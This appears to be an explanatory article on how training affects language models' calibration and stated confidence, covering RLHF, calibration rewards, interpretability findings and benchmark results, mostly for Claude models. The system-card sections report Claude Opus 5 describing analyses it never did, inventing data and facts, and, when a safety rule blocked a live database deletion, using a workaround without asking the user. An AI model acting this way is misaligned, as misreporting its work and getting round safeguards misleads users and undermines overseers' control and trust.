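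Kim and Moon also trained three open models to state their expected accuracy as a percentage, much like the plain-language version that Anthropic had dropped. On new kinds of task, the models' average prediction was within about 2 points of their actual accuracy, compared with 13 to 16 points too high before training. But the models identified the harder of two new tasks only 48% to 68% of the time. In 2022, by contrast, P(IK) often ranked the questions within a new task fairly well but got the overall level wrong. Predicting average accuracy and recognizing which tasks or questions are harder seem to be separate abilities, and training on past results doesn't guarantee either.

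The probabilities of the tokens a model wrote while answering were a better guide to its particular weaknesses than the predictions it stated beforehand. The researchers gave each model five questions of each kind, without telling it whether its answers were right, and averaged these probabilities. For the open models, the average had a correlation of 0.26 with the model's strengths and weaknesses relative to other models, compared with 0.12 for the stated predictions. The researchers could not try this on Claude because it requires token probabilities.

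## What post-training does to calibration

Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless, and its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the miscalibration on three evaluations.

The miscalibration didn't surprise the researchers, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. The same temperature adjustment repaired the calibration on all three evaluations, so RLHF seems to have exaggerated the model's probabilities by a similar amount on each. This fits earlier tests for gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like an ordinary language model run at a lower temperature.

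### Why one temperature could be enough

The 2022 paper doesn't explain the repair mathematically, but the usual form of RLHF suggests an explanation. The model earns a reward for each answer and pays a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. If π₀(y) is the starting probability of answer y, π(y) its new probability, r(y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise the average of:

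r(y) − β × ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

At the optimum this quantity is the same for every answer, since otherwise the model could gain by moving probability from one answer to another. That gives:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

Suppose the reward rises with the logarithm of the starting probability, so that r(y) = k × ln π₀(y). The new probabilities are then proportional to the old ones raised to the power 1 + k/β. This sharpens the distribution exactly as lowering the temperature would, so setting the trained model's temperature to 1 + k/β restores the original probabilities.

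For example, suppose the base model gives the two options in a question 70% and 30%, or odds of 2.33 to 1. Sharpening by a factor of 2.5 raises the odds to 8.3 to 1, a probability of about 89%, and a temperature of 2.5 brings the probability back to 70%.

Real rewards have no particular reason to follow a logarithm, but a reward for being right comes close. Suppose the base model is calibrated and a right answer earns 1. An option with a 70% chance of being right is then worth 0.7 on average and the other option 0.3, and training multiplies the odds by exp(0.4/β). With β at about 0.315, the formula gives these results:

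| Base model's confidence | After training | After training, at temperature 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74% | 60% |
| 70% | 89% | 70% |
| 90% | 99% | 87% |

One temperature fixes most of the damage but not quite all of it, which is roughly what the 2022 test found.

Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, nothing limits the sharpening. If one option is right 70% of the time, always choosing it earns an average reward of 0.7 per question, while choosing it 70% of the time and the other option 30% of the time earns only 0.58. Rewarding right answers therefore pushes the model to stop giving any probability to its second choice, even though that probability showed how unsure it was.

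### What temperature cannot repair

A temperature change never alters which option is most likely, so it can't undo training that favours some answers for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as a pleasing tone. Suppose two questions each have an option at 70%, and such training multiplies the odds of the first by four, giving 90%, and divides the odds of the second by four, giving 37%. The temperature that returns the first to 70% moves the second only to 45%. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature adjustment couldn't fix.

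The repair also works only on token probabilities, not on the percentages or words that a user of Claude reads. A higher temperature would make Claude's choice of percentage, or of words like "probably" and "certainly", more random, but it wouldn't correct an overconfident "95% sure" to 80%. Damage to token probabilities doesn't necessarily carry over to stated percentages. Katherine Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the percentages RLHF models stated were better calibrated than their token probabilities.

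### Which stage does the damage

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. On a subset of the MMLU exam questions, the base model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the post-trained model's confidence matched much less well. The report's chart has results only from before and after the whole of post-training, so it can't show which part of the process made calibration worse.

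*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model: the base model, one trained with supervised fine-tuning, and one trained with supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimization (DPO). Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example replies, while DPO trains it on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The study measures confidence by how the model's probability is spread over answers with different meanings, counting equivalent wordings as one answer.

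The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The paper attributes this to the fact that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning both use a proper loss, a penalty that is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies, while DPO does not. One family of models is weak evidence for a general rule, but the explanation also fits Anthropic's result, since RLHF optimises for preference too.

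### Reward models that favour confidence

Preference training can also raise the confidence a model states. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two small open models before and after preference training. The models gave a confidence score from 0 to 10 with each answer to a multiple-choice question. Their scores were spread across the scale before preference training and were mostly near the top afterward.

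The researchers suspected the reward model, the network trained on people's rankings to score replies during RLHF. To test it, they made two copies of the same reply and attached a random high confidence score (7 to 10) to one and a random low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence copy more reward, even when people had rejected the reply. A model in training can therefore get more reward by stating higher confidence, whether or not it is right.

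Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on preferred replies and low confidence on rejected ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output:

adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

The reward on the right-hand side is for the reply without its confidence score. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 if the reply scores 1 point above the recent average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores 1 point below.

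Neither remedy needs a list of correct answers, which makes both easy to use. But without one, the model learns to be confident when the reward model scores a reply highly, which produces calibration only to the extent that the reward model gives high scores to correct replies.

In one test where Llama3-8B answered common-sense questions without reasoning first, PPO-C gave an ECE of 0.046, compared with 0.173 for ordinary RLHF. AUROC was 0.58 for both, so PPO-C brought the model's stated confidence closer to its overall accuracy but made it no more useful for finding mistakes.

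The paper also states that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but its results on this point are mixed. For Llama3-8B, ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons. On GSM8K word problems with written reasoning, it fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. Accuracy and ECE add up to almost 1 both before and after training, as they would if the model always stated nearly 100% confidence. ECE fell because the model was right more often, not because its stated confidence improved.

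### Reasoning training and the loss of "I don't know"

Developers now train many models to reason at length by rewarding correct final answers to problems that a program can check, such as maths problems. In the simplest version, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. "I don't know" therefore gets the same reward as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the reward but never lower it.

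*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measured abstention using 20 sets of questions, which include more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer. Some of these rest on a false premise, and others omit essential information, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give it. The main score is the share of such questions on which the model declines to give a definite answer, points out the problem or expresses uncertainty.

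The researchers compared two open reasoning models with the ordinary assistants from which their developers had made them:

- DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, made from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct
- s1.1 32B, made from Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct

The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that reasoning training covers best. Letting s1.1 reason longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell.

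These two models learned to reason largely by imitating worked reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. A second experiment comes closer because it uses Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a version from each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing information, and the final stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers reduced it. So preference training, which damaged calibration in Mistral-7B, helped Tülu 3 abstain. Calibration and abstention can diverge because noticing that a question is defective is a different skill from knowing one's own chance of being right.

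The measurements are somewhat noisy because another language model classified each reply as abstaining or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The study didn't include Claude.

The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable without saying so in the reply. If that is right, at least part of what training removes is the habit of reporting doubt, and a different reward might restore it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that even an instruction describing when to abstain helped, though they doubted it fixed the underlying weakness.

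### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward itself. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence c. With z as the outcome (1 or 0), the model earns:

reward = z − (c − z)²

The second term is the Brier score. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a wrong answer loses only 0.01.

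If an answer has a true chance p of being right, the expected reward works out as:

expected reward = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero when c = p, and the remaining term, p², is largest for the answer most likely to be right. So the model does best by giving that answer and stating the probability that it is right.

RLCR needs the correctness term because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Some other penalties can favor deliberately wrong answers even with the correctness term. The logarithmic score, a standard measure for forecasts, is one example. If RLCR used it, an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, stated at 50% confidence, would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% would get 0.

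The researchers trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different passages. They removed some of the relevant passages so that the model would often lack the information it needed. The table compares the trained model with the base model and with a version trained only to be correct, on HotpotQA and on six tests not used in training.

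| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other tests, accuracy | Other tests, ECE | Other tests, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

All of these scores measure stated percentages, so the base model's poor results don't conflict with Anthropic's finding that base models can have well-calibrated token probabilities. A base model hasn't been trained to attach a percentage to its own answer.

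MIT's April 2026 article about the work, *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse and that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90%. Ordinary reinforcement learning did raise ECE on six tests, but it lowered ECE on the seventh, HotpotQA, because accuracy there rose so much. The resulting model's accuracy and ECE add up to about 1 in both cases, and its AUROC is 0.50, so it was probably stating close to 100% confidence for everything. The 90% reduction matches RLCR's result on HotpotQA. On the other tests, RLCR roughly halved the error to 0.21, which is still large, and on unfamiliar tests the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers could add up to more than 100%.

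The new reward improved calibration much more than the extra reasoning about uncertainty did. Prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

Damani and colleagues also tested the token probabilities of the correctness-trained model's final answers. On HotpotQA these had an ECE of 0.36 but an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the AUROC of RLCR's stated percentages. Sharpening would be expected to produce this pattern, in which the probabilities are far too high but the order of the answers is intact, so rescaling might help a good deal. On mathematics the AUROC was 0.52, so the probabilities held almost no information about correctness for rescaling to recover. The researchers think the probabilities are inflated because the model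 usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the token probabilities of the final answer mostly reflect what it has already decided. A temperature of 2.5 is unlikely to help much with this problem.

### Why a calibration reward may not be enough

Wang and colleagues also used RLCR when they lowered Qwen3-8B's ECE without raising its AUROC. Damani and colleagues had improved both. The difference may be due to the starting models, since Damani and colleagues began with a base model, whereas Qwen3-8B was already a finished reasoning model that rarely stated low percentages.

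Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the model produces. If a model states 95% confidence in 99 replies out of 100, training has few chances to reinforce 40%, even when 40% would have received a higher reward. Wang and colleagues proved that the strength of the push towards or away from a given percentage is proportional to how often the model states it.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers give each reply a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the reply's own result (1 or 0). If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the targets average 60%, the same as the success rate. They then select equal numbers of replies for each target, so that low percentages appear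 in training as often as high ones. The fine-tuning trains the model on the stated confidence in every reply, but on the reasoning only in correct replies.

Across 16 tests, starting from CalibSFT improved both calibration and AUROC for all five reinforcement learning methods, with similar accuracy. This suggests that the order of training matters. If a developer adds a calibration reward only at the end, after the model has learned to give 95% confidence for every answer, the resulting percentages may be right on average but reveal little about whether any one answer is correct.

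Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) argue in *CALIBER* that a single percentage is also used for two different estimates. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate its chance of solving the problem, much like P(IK). Afterwards, it can estimate whether a particular answer is right, as with P(True). Their method has the model give both numbers, and trains the first on the success rate over repeated attempts and the second on whether that one answer was right.

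On a set of mathematics problems, this approach gave a 7-billion-parameter model an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method that trained only one number, with accuracy within 2.1 points of the best. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it also had the lowest ECE of the methods compared, though it didn't lead on every measure. *RL-ARC* (2026) similarly trains on the confidence a model states in both its reasoning and its answer.

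### What Anthropic has disclosed

All of these remedies come from experiments on open or much smaller models, and Anthropic has disclosed little about how it trains Claude's confidence. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in Claude's constitution. The constitution's standards for Claude include calibrated uncertainty, so calibration is at least indirectly a training goal. The card's description of the training process doesn't mention a reward for calibration or any other specific method of achieving it.

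According to the same card, paid workers help improve Anthropic's models by selecting preferred replies. The bias that Leng and colleagues found is therefore relevant to Claude, but this doesn't show that Claude has it. Anthropic's reward models may not share the bias, or Anthropic may correct for it.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, also counts calibration as part of honesty. It treats calibration as a standard for judging the model's behaviour, which leaves open how Anthropic trains for it.

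Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a comparison of calibration before and after post-training for any released Claude model, though one could be easy to miss because its system cards are long and numerous. The Fable 5.1 card lists no section on calibration in its contents. Its honesty section covers factual hallucinations, a test called MASK, bias from the model recognising its own work, and the copying of answers. Unless the card specifies otherwise, its results come from the final version of the model.

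Anthropic saves versions of a model at various points in training, so it could probably make the comparison. The comparison would be useful to people who talk to Claude only if it covered stated percentages as well as token probabilities, because training can change one without the other. For now, the nearest equivalent is the 2022 temperature test, which used a model that predates every Claude model Anthropic has sold.

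## Signs of uncertainty inside Claude and in its reasoning

When Claude confidently gives a wrong answer, the model may have had no sign of doubt anywhere inside it, or it may have had one that didn't appear in the reply. Anthropic has looked for these signs in the activations of Claude models and in their thinking text, the reasoning that newer models write before they reply.

### Why Claude 3.5 Haiku declines some questions

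*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces what happens inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024, when it answers or declines a question about a person. A single neuron in a language model usually has several unrelated functions, which makes its activity hard to interpret. So the researchers trained a second network, made of 30 million artificial units called features, to imitate part of Claude. Few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or a medical condition.

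For each prompt, the researchers traced which features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the reply, and grouped features with similar meanings. Because the tracing describes the imitation rather than Claude itself, they then strengthened or suppressed a group of features in Claude and checked whether the reply changed as predicted.

One prompt concerned Michael Batkin, a name the model didn't recognise. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball", a sensible guess for a network trained to predict text, because such a sentence almost always ends with a sport. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no definite record of him.

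In the second case, features related to sport still pushed the model towards naming a sport, but a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer" pushed harder against it. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so declining seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group's activity further, and they also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

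A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan turns off the default. His name activates "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model replies "Basketball". On this account, Claude declines to answer about Batkin because nothing about him turns off the default, so it doesn't have to detect that it has never heard of him.

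### A familiar name without the answer

The researchers also asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and one by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. The table shows the model's replies to all four questions before and after the researchers changed its "known answer" features.

| Question about | Usual reply | Change to "known answer" features | Reply after the change |
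|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppressed | Sometimes "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthened | A false answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A famous paper he didn't write | Suppressed | Declines |

Karpathy's name was familiar enough to activate some of the "known answer" features, though more weakly than Jordan's had. These features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model named a famous paper in Karpathy's field. Batson's name activated none of the "known answer" features.

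The circuit seems to respond to whether a name is familiar, which is a poor guide to whether Claude knows the fact. If it works this way in general, Claude 3.5 Haiku would be especially likely to invent answers to obscure questions about famous people. In the Karpathy error, the features that should have signalled ignorance were themselves suppressed, so it isn't a clear case of hidden doubt either. Their weaker suppression might be a trace of doubt, but two prompts aren't enough to establish that. Someone would have to measure these features on many questions and compare their strength with how often Claude was right, as Anthropic did for P(IK) in 2022.

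Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from the successes, and they think even these reveal only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Some interventions also failed. Activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and the changes that did work were large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers conclude that the circuit is only part of the explanation. An earlier study by Ferrando and colleagues lends the circuit some support. It used a related method and also found features for known and unknown entities that affect whether a model treats a question as answerable.

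### Confident answers after unsure reasoning

In the system card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. This finding comes from the model's thinking text, not its activations, so "unsure" means that the thinking text read like a guess or did not support the final answer. Claude Opus 4.8 summarised about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of Opus 5's reinforcement learning, then combined the summaries to find recurring or unusual behaviour. Various Claude models read about 400 transcripts in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims.

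Most of the cases involved mathematics. In Anthropic's main example, the model was given a multiple-choice puzzle about folding a flat pattern into a cube. In its thinking text, the model recalled that the answer to this kind of puzzle is commonly B, noted that the pattern wasn't clear, and settled on B. It then said in its reply that only one option keeps the diagonals consistent when the pattern is folded. The reply left out the model's doubt and described an analysis it had not carried out.

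Less often, the final answer differed from the one in the thinking text. When asked to score how likely a body of code was to compile, the model repeatedly settled on 0.85 while reasoning, then answered 0.82 without explaining the change. The difference is small, but it shows that the thinking text doesn't fully determine the reply. A model could also be uncertain without writing it down, and this kind of review would miss that.

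Anthropic doesn't say how many cases there were. 1,500 cases would be 0.1% of the episodes, and 150,000 would be 10%. Either number might surprise a reviewer, but they would have very different implications for how far to trust an answer.

The closest available figure to a rate comes from monitoring Anthropic's internal use of Opus 5 and its earlier versions. Fewer than 0.01% of monitored replies were misleading about how the model had reached its answer, counting only cases at least as serious as one that Anthropic describes. In that case, the model calculated a company's working capital as $3,300, found that this wasn't among the options, and tried to guess the answer in the key. It replied that the figure was about $3,600 and gave a calculation that didn't produce it. The monitoring rate is little evidence of how often Opus 5 leaves out milder doubts.

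Training may partly explain the guessing, because rewards for correct final answers discourage "I don't know". Those rewards explain the invented analysis less easily, although a grader that reads explanations might score a confident one higher. Anthropic notes that the model sometimes used clues in the problem to guess about the grader, but doesn't report the rewards for the two example answers. Without those, it's hard to tell whether training was strengthening or weakening the habit.

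### Did the habit last beyond training?

Feedback from testers before Opus 5's release suggests that it did. Anthropic's own testers complained of overconfident and unsupported claims, sometimes based on data the model had made up, and often followed by theatrical retractions. Outside testers reported much the same. Anthropic also had another model, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft of the assessment with internal discussions. Mythos 5 wrote that the draft understated measurements of confident claims that Opus 5 later withdrew, and that such claims seemed to be more common in pilot use. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, revised the draft, and said it planned to develop new measures of overconfidence.

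In about 3,200 simulated sessions per model, a judge model found significantly less "unfaithful thinking" in Opus 5 than in Opus 4.8. Anthropic defines this as behaviour in the thinking text that would surprise someone in an important way if they had seen only the reply. A serious doubt that the reply conceals would count, as would many other things. The training review has no comparable figures for earlier models, so Opus 5 may show this habit no more than its predecessors did.

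Opus 5 also earned a nearly perfect score on Anthropic's "Overconfidence" test, in which a simulated colleague gives Claude a faulty command for an unfamiliar program and asks it to do something similar. Claude scores well if it reads the documentation before running anything that could cause changes. A model with this useful habit could still bluff on a puzzle that has no documentation.

All of this evidence is about Opus 5 only. Anthropic released an upgrade, Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026, and further training could make unreported guesses either more or less common.

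### Doubt that never reaches the thinking text

Anthropic also searched Opus 5's activations for information that appeared in neither the reply nor the thinking text. It used a natural language autoencoder, which translates the activations at each token into a short description. A Claude-based investigator then compared the descriptions with what the model had written.

In a recurring pattern that Anthropic calls "fabrication awareness," the model invented facts while its activations represented them as fabrications. If this holds up, it is the most direct evidence from a Claude model that the network can contain information about accuracy that is missing from the reply.

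This evidence warrants caution because the activations came largely from an early version of Opus 5, and mostly from transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The investigator was also instructed to look for mismatches, and the autoencoder's descriptions are generated text, which may be wrong. Anthropic gives no figures for how often invented facts came without this internal label, or how often true ones came with it. Both figures are needed to measure how well the label separates right answers from wrong ones.

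Another theme resembled the Karpathy case. Opus 5 tried to delete rows from a live database and, when a safety rule blocked it, used a workaround without asking the user. The descriptions of its activations suggested that it was treating the user as having already approved the deletion, although the transcript contains no approval. If the descriptions are accurate, the internal state was itself mistaken, so Claude could have reported it honestly and still misled the user.

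### Accuracy and stated confidence in small open models

Case studies can't show how closely internal signals and stated confidence are related in general. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compared them across four sets of questions in small models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. It did not test Claude.

The researchers gave the models one prompt to answer a question and a separate prompt to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely they were to answer it correctly. They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model had written anything. They then fitted two linear probes, which are formulas that multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. One probe predicted how often the model would get a question right in 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state.

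In the Qwen base model, the accuracy probe's output correlated at 0.80 with how often the model was right. On questions kept back for testing, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers compared the two directions, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

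cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity between the two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. It stayed below 0.04 in every layer of the Qwen model. Because information could be spread over more than one direction, Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the sets was between 76° and 80°, while sets chosen at random averaged 79°.

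That is good evidence that the two probes draw on different parts of the activations, but their readings could still be correlated. If the accuracy probe reads only one neuron and the confidence probe only another, their cosine similarity is 0, but their readings will still tend to rise and fall together if the two neurons' activations do.

The result also depends on the method. Miao and Ungar fitted the two probes to activations from different prompts. When they instead took both directions from the confidence prompt, calculating each as the difference between the average activations for high and low values, the similarity rose to 0.26 in one of the later layers. When a single prompt asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem, the similarity was negative throughout and reached −0.63.

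The researchers attribute the negative result to reasoning, which they think "contaminates" the model's confidence. Their procedure makes this doubtful, because the combined prompt asks for the confidence before the solution, and they describe using activations from the end of the prompt, before any reasoning has taken place. The reasoning therefore can't have changed the activations, though the instruction to do both tasks may have.

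### Does the model know and fail to say?

Miao and Ungar conclude that models have the information they need to state accurate confidence but fail to express it. To support this, they correct the stated percentages by changing the model's activations. For each question, they take a target from the accuracy probe and add a multiple of a "confidence" direction to the activations, choosing the amount that should bring the model's stated confidence to that target.

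On mathematics problems, this lowered the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Confidence directions taken from the base models also worked on the assistants built from them. For example, one lowered the Llama assistant's average stated confidence from 88% to 11%. So post-training had not removed the internal control over stated confidence, though we can't tell from this whether the accuracy signal also remained.

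The accuracy signal might be a by-product of processing a hard question, with no connection to anything the model can use. The probe learned from a record of the model's right and wrong answers, which the model doesn't have when it replies. Similarly, an analyst with a record of a typist's past mistakes might learn to predict new ones from the rhythm of the keystrokes, even if the typist couldn't. The correction from outside can't rule out a by-product, because the probe estimates accuracy and the model only repeats the number it is pushed towards.

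Training a model to report its own confidence is a better test. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with RLCR's reward, which combines correctness with the Brier score. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, the model's later layers favoured high confidence percentages for both right and wrong answers. After training, they shifted the confidence for many wrong answers towards low percentages.

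The rest of the network's activity changed little, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that training had sharpened a weak signal already present in the model. The study shows that the trained model could include useful information about its accuracy in its replies. But training might have taught it to estimate its chances of being right from something else, such as the topic, without using the signal that a probe would have found.

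An experiment that combines the two approaches could separate these explanations:

1. Use a probe to find the accuracy signal in the original model.
2. Train the model to state calibrated confidence.
3. Show the trained model answers it has already given, and remove the original signal from its activations while it states its confidence in them.
4. Repeat the third step with a randomly chosen direction removed instead, to check that any effect isn't just general damage.

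If removing the accuracy signal makes stated confidence much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and removing a random direction doesn't, then training connected the model's replies to information it already held. If nothing changes, the trained model is probably relying on something else. This result would be harder to interpret, because a network can store the same information in several places.

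The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku changed whether it answered, so that model does use its crude familiarity signal. In the cube puzzle, Opus 5's guess was written in its thinking text and still in its context when it wrote the reply, so it very likely had access to that information. Anthropic could test whether the doubt affects the reply's wording by replacing the guess with a sound derivation of the same answer. If the reply were equally confident both times, the doubt would not be affecting its wording.

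## Stated percentages on questions with known answers

Anyone can test Claude's calibration by asking it questions with known answers, asking how sure it is of each answer, and checking whether it was right. Outside researchers have done this since the first Claude models. Their results range from nearly perfect calibration to errors of more than 40 percentage points, sometimes for the same model.

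In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind on several models, including Claude 1 and Claude 2. They compared the percentage a model stated with how often it gave the same answer in ten attempts. Claude 2's percentages were better calibrated than this agreement rate on trivia (an expected calibration error of 0.072 against 0.089) and on TruthfulQA (0.345 against 0.409), but not on SciQ, a set of science exam questions (0.204 against 0.181). Claude 1's percentages were better calibrated only on trivia.

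Asking Claude 2 for four guesses, each with its own probability, cut its expected calibration error on SciQ from 0.204 to 0.048. The same request made no difference on trivia, and on SciQ it made the model's confidence slightly less useful for deciding which answers to keep.

### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models, three of them Claude, and registered their plan of analysis in advance. On most questions the models reasoned briefly, answered, and gave a probability that the answer was right. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. (Weighting the paper's results for each question set by its size gives about 81% and 72%, so the levels are uncertain, but the gap is nine points either way.)

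That gap averages over very different results. The table shows accuracy and then average confidence for the Claude models.

| Question set | Claude Haiku 3 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-EN (questions on a passage) | 88% / 68% | 98% / 84% | 99% / 83% |
| SciQ (science) | 94% / 84% | 97% / 92% | 97% / 92% |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 78% / 90% | 83% / 96% | 84% / 92% |
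| LifeEval (age at death) | 53% / 80% | 54% / 53% | 54% / 50% |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 52% / 89% | 52% / 60% | 52% / 96% |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 29% / 67% | 42% / 81% | 45% / 71% |

All three models were underconfident on the two sets where they scored highest and overconfident on the trivia and the logic puzzles. Haiku 3 was about as confident on the logic puzzles as on the reading passages, although it got 29% of the puzzles and 88% of the reading questions right.

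The two Sonnets may have done poorly on the logic puzzles because the researchers ran them without extended thinking. The paper counts both as reasoning models, but they did worse than the other three reasoning models, which solved 95% to 97% of the puzzles. With extended thinking on, Claude's accuracy and confidence could both be quite different. The puzzle results are also based on only 86 questions, because the researchers dropped any question that one of the eleven models had failed to answer in a usable form.

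In HaluEval, unlike the other sets, the researchers supplied an answer, told the model that it had written this answer itself, and asked for the probability that it was correct. About half the answers were deliberately false. Sonnet 4 averaged 96% across all the answers, so it must have been nearly certain of many false ones. The prompt also told models not to change their previous answer or reasoning, which Sonnet 4 may have taken as a reason to stand by the supplied answers. But Sonnet 3.7 got the same prompt and averaged 60%, so a newer Claude model isn't necessarily better calibrated than an older one.

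### LifeEval

Michael and colleagues devised LifeEval to vary a question's difficulty without changing anything else. In a typical question, the model estimates the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, and gives the probability that its estimate is within five years of the truth.

The researchers don't need real people's deaths to mark the answer. US Social Security life tables give the chance of dying at each age, from which they can calculate the probability that a guess of k, with a margin of r years, is right:

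true probability = Σ S(i) × q(i), for every age i from k − r to k + r

S(i) is the chance that someone of that sex who has already reached the age in the question survives to age i, and q(i) is the chance that they then die at that age. Suppose a woman has reached 100 and has a 40% chance of dying at each age from 100 on. A guess of 101 with a margin of one year covers ages 100, 101 and 102, so its true probability is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.36 × 0.4, or 78%. A model that states 60% confidence in this guess is 18 points underconfident.

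LifeEval compares stated confidence with the probability that an answer is right. Most tests can only compare confidence with whether each answer was right, which is a noisy guide to that probability. A LifeEval guess counts as right if it falls within a set margin of 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, and a smaller margin makes the question harder. Even ideal guesses would be right only 56.8% of the time on average.

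| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Hard-easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 79.8% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 0.040 | 0.180 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0% | 49.8% | 0.063 | 0.327 |

The three models guessed about equally well, so the differences in calibration come almost entirely from their confidence. Sonnet 4 was slightly underconfident and Haiku 3 was overconfident by 27 points.

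The last column gives the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, where difficulty is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess is right. A model that guesses well but always states the same confidence has a slope of 1, because each extra point of difficulty lowers its accuracy by a point. The slope is 0 if confidence falls as fast as accuracy. Haiku 3 stated roughly 80% whether its answer had to be within one year or twenty, while Sonnet 3.7's confidence reflected most of the change in difficulty.

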